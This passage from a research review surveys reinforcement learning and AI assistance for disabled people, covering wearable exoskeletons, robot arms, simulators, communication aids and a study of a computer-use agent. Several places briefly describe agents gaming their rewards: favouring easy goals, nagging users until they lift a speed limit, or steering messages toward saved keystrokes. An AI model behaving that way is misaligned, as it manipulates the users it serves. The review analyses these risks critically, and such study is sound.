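Preference may not be the right thing to maximise when adjusting an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to help them walk. Dennler and colleagues point to earlier work that used CMA-ES to adjust an exoskeleton for each wearer, minimising the energy they spent walking. The wearer's opinion played no part in the score. Researchers could use the same method to find the setting the wearer likes best by asking for rankings instead of measuring energy.

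The setting that saves the most energy may not be the one the wearer prefers. A strong push at the ankle might save the most energy but make the wearer feel unsteady. Suppose the most efficient setting reduces the energy used in walking by 20% and the wearer's favourite reduces it by 14%. The wearer gives up those 6 percentage points for steadiness, comfort or a more natural gait, none of which the energy measurement includes. The wearer may also be unaware of the difference, since tiredness builds up over an hour and a trial may last two minutes.

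A fair comparison would let the wearer try both settings without knowing which is which, measure energy use in each, and repeat the test on another day. The wearer could then choose a setting knowing the results. They might set a constraint, such as an energy saving of at least 10%, and within it prefer whatever feels steadiest. On the way to a distant shop, they might choose efficiency instead.

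### Scoring personal goals on a common scale

A person's choices between movements show how they like a task done, but not what they want assistance to achieve over several months. Rehabilitation clinicians set and score such longer-term goals using a method called goal attainment scaling. The person and the clinician agree on a few goals and describe in advance five levels of success for each. The expected result scores 0, better results score +1 and +2, and worse ones score −1 and −2.

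For the user of a robot arm, one goal might be to drink without a carer's help. Managing this at lunch might score 0, at every meal +1, and at any time of day +2. Another user might want to eat with friends without being rushed, and might not care who holds the cup. A formula combines the scores:

T = 50 + 10 × Σwx / √(0.7 × Σw² + 0.3 × (Σw)²)

Here x is the score for each goal and w is that goal's importance. The 0.3 reflects an assumption that progress on one goal tends to go with progress on another. A person who achieves exactly what they expected gets 50. With two equally important goals, scores of +1 and 0 give 56, and +1 on both gives 62.

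Unlike a count of completed reaches, these scores let researchers compare how well an arm serves people who want different things. But a score of 50 means only that a person achieved what they expected. Someone with modest expectations can score higher than someone who achieved more, and a cautious clinician can lower the goals.

The scale is better suited to judging an agent than to training it. A score that arrives after three months gives little guidance about which of a hundred thousand movements helped. And if the agent had any part in setting the goals, a reward based on the score would favour easy goals. This is an example of a wider problem, in which agents change the preferences they are supposed to serve.

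### Who sets a standard, and who may waive it

None of these systems let users decide what counted as good enough. In PAVE, researchers chose the pass mark of 85 and a language model applied it. In *When Interfaces Speak*, a language model revised and reviewed the scoring rules without human intervention. Those rules penalise any label longer than five words. A standard like this can look technical but reflect somebody's preference, since some people with cognitive disabilities may find a longer explanation easier to follow.

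Besides rating the finished product, disabled people could choose the criteria, set the minimums and check where the reward doesn't match their experience. Because they disagree with each other, a shared standard should cover only what has to be the same for everyone, and each person should be able to set the rest.

Some standards should also be open to exceptions. The UN committee on disability rights insists on the right to take risks, and non-disabled people take small ones whenever they carry a full cup across a room. In the earlier example, a user could keep the 1% limit on the chance of a spill for tea but raise it to 3% for cold water, and the arm would then use the fast movement for the water. Such an exception is easy to state as a constraint. In a weighted sum, reducing the penalty for spills changes every choice that involves a spill, in ways the user cannot easily foresee.

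A person's authority to waive a standard is strongest when the risk is theirs alone. A user may let a robot arm move faster near their own face, but not near a visitor's. The law may also require a manufacturer to keep some limits fixed. The manufacturer should tell users which ones, so that a user who finds the arm too slow knows whether to change a setting or complain to the company.

A user's preferences can't change whether an answer is correct, but users can decide how certain an assistant must be before it answers. A blind or low-vision user looking for a favourite mug may be happy with a guess that is right 70% of the time, as long as the assistant says it is guessing. The same user might want the assistant to be nearly certain about which box holds the evening pills, and otherwise to say that it cannot tell.

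The agent should not infer a waiver from the user's behaviour. A user who often pushes the joystick hard may want a higher speed limit, or may have spasms. The reward also should not depend on whether the user agrees to a waiver. If faster deliveries earn more reward and the user can lift the speed limit, RL could favour an agent that keeps asking until the user gives in. A safer design puts the limits in a settings menu that the agent cannot change, where the user can restore the original limits as easily as they changed them.

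## How can an agent learn from few and varied users?

Even with a good reward, an RL agent needs a great deal of practice to learn. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) gave each robot 50,000 practice attempts at a single task, such as helping someone drink from a cup. Each attempt lasted 20 seconds, so a real person would have had to sit through 278 hours of practice. If one attempt in a thousand hurt the person, practice would cause 50 injuries.

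Disabled participants can provide only a tiny fraction of the data that reinforcement learning usually needs. *AdaptaFace* (2026), which helps people control a device with facial gestures, planned to collect 160 gestures from each participant with motor impairments. Its total of 2,560 gestures implies 16 participants. People with the same diagnosis can also move very differently, and one person may move differently in the morning and the evening, so data from 15 users may be of little use for the sixteenth. Researchers therefore have the agent do most of its practice in simulation, then try to make it learn quickly from the person who uses the device.

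### Practising on simulated bodies

Assistive Gym simulates a robot helping a person with six tasks, including drinking, dressing and washing in bed. The simulated person has 40 movable joints, an average build and one of three impairments, chosen at random. For tremor, the program shifts each joint of the arm or head back and forth around the angle the person intends:

angle at step t = intended angle + ε × (−1)^t

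Here ε is a fixed number between 0 and 20 degrees. If ε is 10 and the person tries to hold their elbow at 90 degrees, the elbow jumps between 80 and 100 degrees. For weakness, the program multiplies the maximum force of each joint by a number between 0.25 and 1. For a limited range of motion, it multiplies the joint's limits by a number between 0.5 and 1.

Erickson and colleagues trained robots with a person who held still, then with a person who learnt to help, for example by turning an arm so the robot could reach an itch. For each task, the table shows the success rate of the best of four robots.

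| Task | Person holds still | Person helps |
|---|---|---|
| Scratching an itch | 54% | 68% |
| Washing in bed | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |

The person's own movement matters. But each robot was tested with the same simulated partner it had trained with, so the two could have adapted to each other in ways that a new partner would not match.

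Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, tested how well robots assist unfamiliar partners. They created 630 simulated partners for each task, with different impairments and different preferences about force, speed and repeated touching. Robots trained with some of these partners did worse with others whose combinations of preferences were new. The gap shrank when the training partners resembled the test partners, which is a reason to simulate as wide a range of people as possible. Assistax runs up to 412 times faster than Assistive Gym, but partly because it builds people and furniture from simple rigid shapes, without cloth or soft flesh.

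Other simulators are designed to model bodies more realistically. *RCareWorld* (2022) bases its simulated people on clinical measurements of joint range and muscle strength, and was designed with occupational therapists, caregivers and care recipients.

A better score in simulation may not mean that a robot works better with real people. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) used virtual reality headsets to put eight able-bodied people into the simulation. Robots trained in Assistive Gym performed poorly with these participants, and in early trials some failed to move towards the person's body. The simulated people used in training had fixed heights and never bent at the waist. After the researchers varied height and waist bend in training, the robots did significantly better with real people. Yet the old and new robots had scored about the same with simulated people, so testing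 in simulation would not have exposed the fault.

### Simulated partners who need different help

A household robot also has to work out what its partner can do. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark in which a helper watches a simulated partner through its own camera and helps carry objects to a destination. The partners include a child, a frail person with a sixth of the usual strength, and a wheelchair user who can reach things between 0.25 and 1.5 metres from the floor. An action beyond a partner's limits can still succeed, but its chance of success falls exponentially with how far it exceeds them.

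In one task, furniture blocked the way between most rooms. The wheelchair user moved 7% of the objects alone, 44% with a helper that followed hand-written rules, and 42% with a helper based on the language model GPT-4. With a helper given the goal and a perfect view of the objects, the pair moved 60%. Across the indoor tasks, at most 47% of the objects delivered by helpers without this information were ones their partner wanted. These tests date from mid-2024, so current models would probably do better.

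The language-model helpers often carried objects themselves instead of clearing the furniture, which left the wheelchair user stuck. Clearing the way would also have gotten more objects moved here. But as in the Minecraft study, the score doesn't depend on who did the work, so a faster helper could get the highest score while its partner remained blocked by furniture.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated partners follow fixed rules, lack the diversity of real people and represent only some constraints. They also treat disability only as lost ability, modelling a wheelchair user as a standard person who has less reach and cannot get past obstacles. A real wheelchair user may own a grabber, keep everyday things on low shelves and know which doorway to avoid.

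### What a simulated user leaves out

Simulated users can also respond to things that would hardly affect a person. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) used RL to train 247 simulated users to point at targets or follow them. Each had a realistic model of an arm and its muscles, and they differed only in the task and in how light or dark the objects and background were during training.

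Those trained with black objects on a black background performed best, though most people would find such a target hard to see. They were also the least robust, and failed at pointing after even small changes in brightness. Selder and colleagues suggest that they may have learnt a shortcut, treating every pixel that wasn't pure black as an object. A grey background would then look like one large object.

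This matters when a simulated user replaces a person in a test. A designer comparing dark and light versions of a communication screen might conclude that the dark one is easier to use, even though the difference comes entirely from the simulation. Selder and colleagues recommend distrusting any simulated user trained in a single visual setting and checking it at several brightness levels. They did not compare their simulated users with people, so passing that check would show only that a simulated user is consistent.

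Assistive Gym also doesn't model refusal. The simulated person who helps shares the robot's reward, so they always act to make the task succeed. In the feeding task, the robot is rewarded for bringing the spoon closer to the mouth. If a real person turned their head away because they had eaten enough, this reward would still favor following their mouth with the spoon. A designer could add simulated people who change their minds, turn away or say "stop", and reward the robot for withdrawing.

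### Why imitating an impairment gives weak evidence

Researchers often test assistive agents with non-disabled people, sometimes asking them to imitate an impairment by using one hand, wearing a brace or shaking a joystick. This recreates a visible limitation but little of the experience of living with it. A person who has had limited movement for twenty years has developed techniques that assistance might disrupt, which someone who has worn a brace for an hour hasn't had time to learn. The imitator also isn't in pain, doesn't tire in the same way and can stop at any time.

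Data from people imitating a tremor is poor for the same reason. They still know which way they mean to push the joystick, and may steady their hand as the arm nears the cup. An agent trained on this data would rely on clearer signals than a user with a real tremor can give, and would start moving too early, as in the earlier example.

The people who test a device can be very different from the people it is for. The RL-controlled wheelchair in *PulseRide* (2025) adjusts its assistance to the user's exertion, but the ten people who tested it were aged 19 to 30 and had no disabilities. The researchers also excluded anyone with a cardiovascular or musculoskeletal condition, which could change how much exertion is safe.

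Non-disabled testers are good at finding faults. The eight people in virtual reality exposed a serious one without a robot hitting any disabled person. If a system fails with non-disabled testers, it probably isn't ready for anyone. If it succeeds, researchers still need to find out whether it helps disabled users. Some recent studies have recruited disabled users from the start. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), ten adults with paralysis described how they wanted a robot to behave, though the study concerned settings such as speed and distance, not how the robot learns to move.

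### Estimating what one person can do

Even with a good simulation, the agent has to adapt to the person it is helping. *Online Human Capability Estimation through Reinforcement Learning and Interaction* (Sun, Cohn and Leonetti, 2023) combines RL with Bayes' rule to estimate what that person can do. Suppose a robot guiding someone through a building drives too fast and leaves them behind. With ordinary RL, the robot learns that driving fast is bad in that corridor, then has to learn it again in the next one. If it also estimates whether the person can walk fast, it can apply what it learned everywhere.

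The designer first lists the relevant capabilities and states which robot actions depend on them. In simulation, the robot then learns the best policy for each combination. Two capabilities give four policies, and four capabilities give sixteen. When the robot meets a real person, it continues to learn by RL, and after every ten actions it asks which kind of user would best explain the choices it has learnt to make:

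P(c | actions) ∝ P(c) × π(a₁ | s₀, c) × π(a₂ | s₁, c) × …

Here c is a combination of capabilities, and π(a | s, c) is the probability that the policy for a user with those capabilities chooses action a in state s. The calculation leaves out actions the robot took only to explore, because they don't reflect what it has learnt. If the probability that the user has a capability falls below a threshold, the robot stops using any action that requires it.

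Suppose a robot arm can either hand the user a cup or hold it to their lips, and starts out 80% sure that the user can grip a cup. The policy for people who can grip chooses the lips 10% of the time, and the policy for people who can't chooses them 60% of the time. If the robot has learnt to choose the lips twice in a row with this user, the probability that they can grip is

0.8 × 0.1² / (0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.6²) = 0.008 / 0.080 = 10%.

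With a threshold of 50%, the robot stops offering the cup to the user's hand.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, guiding a person and tidying objects together, and on a real robot that searched rooms with a human partner. In simulation, robots that estimated a person's capabilities earned higher rewards from early on than robots using RL alone. Because RL alone needed thousands of attempts, a comparison on the real robot was infeasible. Over several hundred actions in each real trial, the robot estimated whether its partner could walk fast, see distant objects, tell red from orange and locate sounds. The average estimates from five trials were eventually correct for all three combinations of capabilities tested. The paper reports no disabled participants.

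The method cannot distinguish a user who is unable to do something from one who doesn't want to. If a user has the robot hold the cup to their lips when they are tired, it may stop offering the cup to their hand. The mistake could persist, because the robot can't learn that the user would take the cup if it never offers it. In a later thesis, *Robot Adaptability to People with Different Capabilities through Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2024) reports accurate estimates in both fixed and changing environments. Even so, the robot should show the user what it has concluded and let them switch the action back on.

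### Learning from a user's own repetitions

People repeat many daily tasks, so a robot can learn from each repetition. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) does this with imitation learning, which copies what a person did instead of searching for actions that earn a reward. One neural network infers the current task from how the user has been steering, and another predicts what they would do next. A third estimates how familiar the steering is, which sets α, the robot's share of control. When the user does something new, α falls and control returns to them.

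In the first study, ten non-disabled people used a joystick to make a robot arm open a drawer. After six repetitions, they steered for significantly less of the task. An older method, which chose between two preset goals, wrongly identified the user's goal as a notepad beside the drawer and resisted the user's steering until the arm got stuck. In a second study, with ten other non-disabled people and α limited to 0.6, nine preferred SARI to both an earlier learning method and no assistance.

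The limit on α matters when the robot is confident but wrong. Suppose it steers towards the cup while the user wants the pill box, 30 centimetres away. If each pulls in proportion to the distance left to their own goal, the arm stops where the two pulls balance, α × 30 centimetres from the pill box. That is 18 centimetres if α is 0.6 and 9 if it is 0.3. Jonnavittula and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. They also show that the risk is greatest when a new goal is close to an old one, because the robot then has the most trouble telling them apart.

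A disabled person who regularly uses wheelchair-mounted arms took part in a one-hour pilot, operating the robot remotely through a web page. They made six attempts, one at each of two tasks with each of three methods. SARI reduced the time they spent steering and rarely worked against their inputs. But experts had already taught the robot both tasks, so the pilot did not test whether the robot could learn from a disabled user's own repetitions.

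Those repetitions could take hours. The man in the feeding study who had his own robot arm needed 45 minutes for a piece of fruit, so six demonstrations would take him four and a half hours. A carer could give the first demonstrations, but the robot would then learn the carer's way of doing the task. ASHA reduces this burden by learning to move the arm before the user starts.

### When the person and the device learn at once

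The user is learning as well. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "communicative capital" for the means of communication that a person and a device build up by working together. These might include a muscle signal whose meaning both have learnt, or a sound that indicates what the device will do next. Building this capital takes effort at first and brings benefits later.

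Prosthetic arms often have more joints than the user has clear muscle signals to control them, so the user has to switch from one joint to the next. Pilarski and colleagues describe a prosthetic arm that learnt to predict which joint its user would want next and suggested that one first. In tests with amputees and non-amputees, this reduced the number of switches and the time a task took. When the arm switched joints by itself, users began moving the next joint before they heard the sound that announced the change. Users who understood the learning system better tended to act in ways that helped it learn.

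The user and the agent both learn, and each changes what the other is trying to learn. RL normally assumes that T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, stays the same. If the user's behavior affects the next state, that probability changes whenever the user improves, tires or finds a way around the agent's mistakes. Every update to the agent also changes what happens when the user pushes the joystick.

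Suppose the cup is 20 centimetres away and a user's push moves the arm 40. The user decides to push half as hard next time. Overnight, the agent also halves its response to each push, so the arm moves only 10 centimetres. If the user then pushes twice as hard and the agent doubles its response, the arm moves 40 again. If each instead makes only half the correction that would be needed if the other stayed the same, the arm moves 22.5 centimetres on the second attempt and 20.1 on the third. The agent could also stay the same, as a musical instrument does, while the user learns.

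An agent could therefore update at times the user knows about and keep the old version so the user can return to it. SARI retrains between tasks instead of during them, but as users come to trust the robot, they may stop steering, which leaves it with nothing new to copy. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest that the robot store interactions selectively.

Teaching can also be tiring. Pilarski and colleagues report that people could improve a robot arm's performance by rewarding it while they controlled it, but that doing both might require more mental effort. The device can help by giving users better signals. In *Learning to Partner*, Parker (2024) studied prosthetic feedback that adapts during use and concluded that it may encourage people to engage more deeply with the device, although the last experiment used a simulated prosthesis.

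### Exploring without hurting anyone

Exploration means trying actions that don't currently look best, and near a person's face a random action can be dangerous. One safeguard is to make harmful actions impossible. Assistive Gym, for example, limits the strength of the robot's motors. It also subtracts reward when the robot presses near its target with more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-litre bottle of water, but the robot could still incur that penalty to finish the task.

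*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why success rates are a poor guide to safety. It simulates robot-assisted bathing on a body calibrated with a care manikin. A controller combining fixed routines with a language model completed 102 of 140 attempts, but in 23 of those it touched the wrong part of the body or pressed too hard. The force limits were 35 newtons for the arm and 21 for the abdomen, about a third of the force at which people in an earlier study began to feel pain. Even these limits could be too high for someone with fragile skin or no feeling in their arm.

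A robot can make some of its early mistakes on a physical stand-in for the user. *Physical Twins* (2026) describes a mechanical replica of a patient that reproduces the limits of joints such as the shoulder, so a robot can practise moving a body without endangering a patient. The replica's designers say useful assistance will still require learning in the real world and more attention to how users differ.

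An agent can also learn offline, from recordings of earlier sessions, without touching anyone. But it may overvalue a harmful movement that nobody recorded, because nothing in the data shows the harm. Offline training therefore has to keep the agent's movements close to those that people or robots have already made safely.

PPO, the RL algorithm used in Assistive Gym, helps keep policy updates small by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one update. An action's probability might rise from 10% to 12% in one update, but after five such updates it would be about 25%. So a designer should also compare each new policy with the last one that people found safe.

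When the agent explores, it can choose more sensible actions than random ones. In one simulated test by Sun and colleagues, the robot explored 40% of the time. At first, it followed a pre-trained policy in three quarters of those cases, so only 10% of its actions were random. The robot relied on that policy less over time, which would make random actions more common unless the designer also reduced exploration. A wheelchair-mounted arm could experiment with which side of the table to approach from, while keeping its force and speed near the user's face fixed. The user should be able to forbid experiments on a day when they are tired.

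Testing cannot replace these limits, because there are too few users to reveal rare accidents. If an arm brought a cup to people's lips 160 times without hurting anyone, the true injury rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.9%. At that rate, someone who drinks ten times a day would be injured more than once a week.

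## Who is the author when an agent helps someone communicate?

When a communication aid speaks the wrong sentence, listeners assume the user meant it, so the mistake is harder to notice than when a robot arm brings the wrong cup. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the methods people use when they cannot rely on speech, from boards of letters and pictures to devices that read typed text aloud.

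Composing a message this way is slow because each letter takes a deliberate movement. *What I Think about When I Type about Talking* (Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson, 2025) reports that people who type with one finger, a mouse or their eyes usually produce 8 to 10 words a minute. People who select letters with a switch average about 1.7, while people speak at 120 to 185. A pause of more than three seconds is awkward in conversation, but a twelve-word sentence that takes five seconds to say takes over a minute to type and about seven minutes with a switch.

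Software can help a user write a message by predicting the next word, expanding a few letters into a phrase, or generating a whole reply before the user has typed anything. The more of the message it supplies, the less effort the user spends and the less of the wording is theirs.

### Learning from the backspace key

*X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) trained an early typing interface by RL from users' corrections. The user looks at one of eight words on a screen, and the software guesses which one from webcam images. The reward is 1 if the user keeps the word and 0 if they press backspace. People delete mistakes anyway, so this feedback takes no extra effort.

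A neural network learns to predict the reward, and X2T combines its prediction with the original gaze software's estimate:

score = P(user keeps the word | gaze) × P(word | gaze, original software)

Suppose the original software gives "toast" a probability of 50% and "tea" 30%. The network predicts from this user's past corrections that they would be 10% likely to keep "toast" and 80% likely to keep "tea". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives "toast" a score of 0.05 and "tea" 0.24, so X2T types "tea".

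Twelve people with an average age of 21 took part, and the paper does not say whether any had a disability. Over 250 selections, X2T was more accurate than the fixed interface for ten of the twelve people. The fixed interface became less accurate during the session, perhaps because people moved their heads or the light changed, while X2T stayed accurate. In a pilot with one person who had a brain implant, X2T picked the right one of four buttons 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for an older decoder on the same signals. Software supplied the backspaces in that pilot, so the pilot didn't test learning from the person's own corrections.

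The gaze participants typed sentences the researchers had given them, so each word was either right or wrong. In conversation, a user may keep a word they didn't want because replacing it takes too long, and X2T would count that as a success. When Gao and colleagues reversed some of the rewards at random, X2T still did better than the fixed interface unless the feedback was pure noise. But these false successes wouldn't be random, because people settle for words the interface already offers, and training on those choices would make it offer the same words more often.

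### Sentences from initials

For people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that takes away movement and often speech, eye-gaze typing is often the only way left to use a computer. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) presents SpeakFaster, a system that lets users type only the first letter of each word. For "I saw him play in the bedroom", the user types "ishpitb". A language model uses these letters and the conversation so far to offer five sentences, and the device speaks the one the user selects. If none is right, the user can spell out part of a word, such as "bedr", or choose a sentence that is nearly right and replace the wrong word. They can also spell out every word, so they can still write any sentence they want.

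In a simulation with a user who made no mistakes, SpeakFaster saved 66% of keypresses and ordinary word prediction saved 48%. Initials alone were enough for about two thirds of the sentences, but for only about half as many when the model had no access to the conversation. Users therefore get the full benefit only if the device processes what other people say.

*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023 preprint) gives the results in words per minute for two men with ALS.

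| | Usual gaze keyboard | SpeakFaster |
|---|---|---|
| First man, sentences supplied by researchers | 4.05 | 6.54 |
| First man, his own replies | 4.37 | 6.38 |
| Second man | 8.1 | 10.4 |

The first man's gain was statistically significant only for the supplied sentences. The second man's result compares 27 phrases from test conversations with six months of everyday typing, so some of the difference may come from what he was saying.

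Reading the suggestions takes time too, so the system helps most when each keypress is slow. The first man needed 3.5 to 5 seconds for each keypress, but about 13 seconds to choose a sentence when he knew the exact wording and 21 when he was composing his own. Nineteen people who typed by hand on a phone also saved many keypresses, but they were no faster because reading and choosing took up the time they saved.

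### How a reward for saved keystrokes can cost a joke

Suppose a carer says it is time for the evening pills, and a person who types by gaze wants to answer, "After my tea, you tyrant". With a system like SpeakFaster, they type "amt,yt", and the first suggestion is "After my tea, yes thanks". This fits the initials and gives the same practical answer, but it loses the joke. The user can speak the suggestion with one more press. Restoring the joke takes 11 presses after the first six, because the user has to open the sentence for editing, replace "yes" with "you", select "thanks", spell out "tyrant" and press the speak button.

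A common measure of effort saved is

saving = 1 − presses / characters in the message spoken

Both messages have 24 characters.

| Message spoken | Presses | Time at 4 seconds each | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| After my tea, yes thanks | 7 | 28 seconds | 71% |
| After my tea, you tyrant | 17 | 68 seconds | 29% |

An agent with this reward earns more than twice as much when the user gives up the joke. Making the edit easier doesn't remove the problem. If the agent offered "tyrant" as a replacement word, the intended message would take 12 presses and save 50%, still less than 71%. A reward based on backspaces wouldn't capture the loss either, because the user deleted nothing. And if the agent learns from accepted messages, "yes thanks" will be even more likely to appear first next time, regardless of what happens to the user's own way of talking in the long run.

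The formula has no term for the message the user had in mind. Researchers could estimate the loss by turning suggestions off for a random share of messages and comparing the wording. They could also occasionally ask users whether a message was what they meant, though answering takes effort.

### Timing is part of the message

The user may still be right to choose the quick version, because the carer may have left the room by the time the joke is ready. Gavin Clifton, an author who uses AAC, makes this case for AI assistance in *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait* (Communication Matters, 2026). He answers the worry that AI will make a disabled person sound less like themselves by saying that the man who built every sentence letter by letter while the banter moved on "wasn't the authentic me". He now uses a tool that turns a few keywords into relaxed banter. When he writes songs with a group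 of disabled and non-disabled musicians, they use no generative AI, and he values the slowness. He wants to choose the pace instead of having his disability set it.

Other AAC users have also accepted some loss of control in return for speed. In *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024), five AAC users tried four interfaces for making a joke during a conversation. One generated a joke automatically. Another let users select the remarks they wanted to joke about, then offered three jokes they could edit. The editable version did best at matching what people wanted to say, and three of the five rated it positively. But some participants liked the automatic version because it took so few steps, and one called it the best so far. The conversations were role-plays with a researcher, so participants did not risk offending a friend.

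In Valencia, Cave and colleagues' *The less I type, the better* (2023), 12 AAC users tried a language model that extended short replies, answered questions about their lives and wrote requests for help. They thought it could save time as well as physical and mental effort, but wanted the phrases to reflect their own style. Style can be hard to separate from meaning. When someone asked how things were going and the user typed "OK", the model's suggestions included "It's going pretty OK" and "I'm doing well, thanks", the second of which would be untrue for a person who is only just coping.

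*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes agency in conversation as the ability to take part on time, keep authorship and remain recognisable as oneself. Saving keystrokes helps people take part on time, but it can weaken their authorship and make them less recognisable as themselves.

### Designs that keep the user's words

Several suggestions give the user a real choice only if they differ in meaning. Five polite ways to agree are less useful to the gaze typist than one agreement, one refusal and one joke. More options also take longer to read, and in the SpeakFaster simulation the keystroke savings levelled off at about five options. The first man with ALS chose single words in 5 to 7 seconds, much faster than he chose sentences, so an agent could offer alternatives for just the word that sets the tone.

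Users who can edit a suggestion before it is spoken can treat it as a draft. In *Why So Serious?*, one participant took a joke about confusing a trench coat with a dinosaur costume and added "... or is it?" to make it more sarcastic. The same person often read the suggestions and then typed a joke of their own. A different interface, one of four in the study, spoke a joke as soon as the user selected it, which was quick but left no chance to edit. Being able to edit helps less if someone finds the controls hard to use. Two participants, one using a joystick and one using eye gaze, struggled even to scroll through the conversation.

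A personal vocabulary reduces the need for editing. Waller and colleagues built GenieTalk, which suggests only whole sentences the user has said before and lets them reuse just the beginning. If it offers "I went home last night in a taxi", the user can keep "I went home last night" and continue with a story about the cat. Waller, who sometimes uses AAC herself, says that with GenieTalk, "My words appear at my fingertips". GenieTalk can also preserve unusual grammar that a general model would correct. But it can't suggest a sentence for something the user has never said, and the evidence is one designer's experience of her own system.

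A model trained on one person's messages can go beyond what that person has already said. In *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025), the lead author, a full-time AAC user, recorded 19,764 of his messages over seven months, then spent three months using a language model trained on most of them. It completed sentences in his own mixture of Spanish and English, and once suggested an Argentine word that was not in the training data but was exactly what he would have said. It also brought up his religion when he was introducing himself to an academic.

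He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%, most often taking a single word. On average, he rated his control over his voice 3.9 out of 5. These results suggest that the model didn't take over his speech. But he typed at about 31 words a minute without it, so ignoring a suggestion took him little effort. Someone who types 1.7 words a minute with a switch would find the same suggestion much harder to refuse.

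He once accepted the ending "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", which was accurate, although he had not planned to say it. It seems reasonable to call him the author of that sentence, because he read it, agreed with it and could easily have written something else. People adopt each other's phrases in much the same way. He was less comfortable with a gradual pull towards familiar topics and vocabulary, which he felt was narrowing his expression.

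Recording his speech had already changed it. He swore less, avoided gossip and dark jokes, and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. He and his colleagues then filtered offensive language out of the training data, partly because he wanted to decide for himself when to swear. Both changes made the model politer than he was. A user who wants their whole personality in the model needs to be able to pause the recording without losing the device's other functions, and to see and correct what the model has learnt.

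### Should listeners know which words were generated?

Beth Moulam, who uses AAC, warns in *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC* (2026) that predicted replies could give more vulnerable users answers they would not have chosen, which raises the question of whose words they are. She worries that these users may find it harder to reject a suggestion. On her reading, the European Union's AI Act appears to require labels on AI-generated content.

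Labels marking AI-generated words could protect users when a reply has serious consequences, such as agreeing to medical treatment, but they could also make listeners doubt everything a person says. *Let's look before we leap*, by the AAC software company AssistiveWare, reports that professionals worry about language models altering or inventing content, while AAC users also worry about being unfairly judged over whether their words are their own. *I, Robot?* describes a similar doubt among its lead author's friends, who usually read his screen as he types and so could see suggestions before he had accepted them. One friend said that since he started using the app, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

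Deciding what a label should count is also difficult. In the tea example, the user typed 6 of the 24 characters. If they had wanted to say "After my tea, yes thanks" all along, the message would be entirely theirs, even though the software filled in most of the letters. But the same label would hide that they had settled for something else if they had wanted to make the joke. A private record of what the user typed, what the device suggested and what the user changed would be more informative. The user could show it to someone when authorship mattered, without having to mention the software's help in every conversation.

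Moulam also wants audit trails that explain when an algorithm has changed the data behind a device. She points out that a simple on/off button for AI isn't enough, because a user might misunderstand it or change the setting by accident. She worries that if a supplier replaces a language model designed for AAC users with a mainstream one, the new model may not predict what disabled people want to say, and they will have to spell out more words. She is also concerned that an AI voice might require a subscription or work only online, so a missed payment or a weak signal could leave its user unable to speak.

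## How well do current agents work in everyday use?

In most of the studies described so far, people did assigned tasks for an hour or two with a researcher nearby. In daily life, people choose their own tasks, and nobody clears obstacles out of the way first. A few recent studies of agents that operate computers and robots that feed people come closer to everyday conditions.

### Three weeks with a computer-use agent

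*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a diary study in which eight blind people used a computer-use agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks. The participants, aged 24 to 68, all relied on screen readers, which read the screen aloud. They gave commands in ordinary language to a program called OLLA, which sent each command to GPT-5 with a screenshot and the list of buttons and menus that Windows provides to assistive software. GPT-5 chose an action, OLLA carried it out and announced it, and the cycle repeated until GPT-5 marked the task as done.

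Participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 applications, including Word, Excel, Zoom and Spotify. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models.

| Model | Completed | Partly completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

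GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be due to chance (p = 0.071). Participants also chose their commands while using GPT-5, and some stopped attempting the kinds of task it failed at, which probably biased the comparison towards GPT-5. The study used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, and stronger models have appeared since, so current agents would probably complete more of these commands.

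In 24.6% of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts, it chose an action that didn't match the screen, such as looking for a control under the wrong tab. In 21.4%, it failed to find a control hidden behind another menu. For example, agents could set narrow margins in Word because that option appears in a list, but custom margins require a separate dialog box, and in one case the agent told the user that Word had no such option. GPT-5 also followed familiar procedures when the screen showed something different, for instance using Word's steps in OneNote.

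Other attempts went wrong near the end. One agent selected the PDF format but never clicked "Save", and another kept adding sheets to a spreadsheet because it didn't recognise that it had finished. When GPT-5 completed only part of a task, it had done 68% of the necessary steps on average. That can still leave a blind user with a lot of work. If the agent changes the font but not the size, a sighted person may notice at a glance, while a blind person has to check the formatting with a screen reader.

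Kodandaram and colleagues suggest training agents with rewards for progress towards the goal, following the user's instructions, asking for clarification and recovering from mistakes. Rewarding progress needs care, because if the reward for each task were the fraction of steps completed, GPT-5 would have averaged 0.525 + 0.343 × 0.683 ≈ 0.76, although it finished only about half the tasks. An agent that undoes its changes, or tells the user exactly which step is missing, should receive a higher reward than one that stops silently after the same number of steps.

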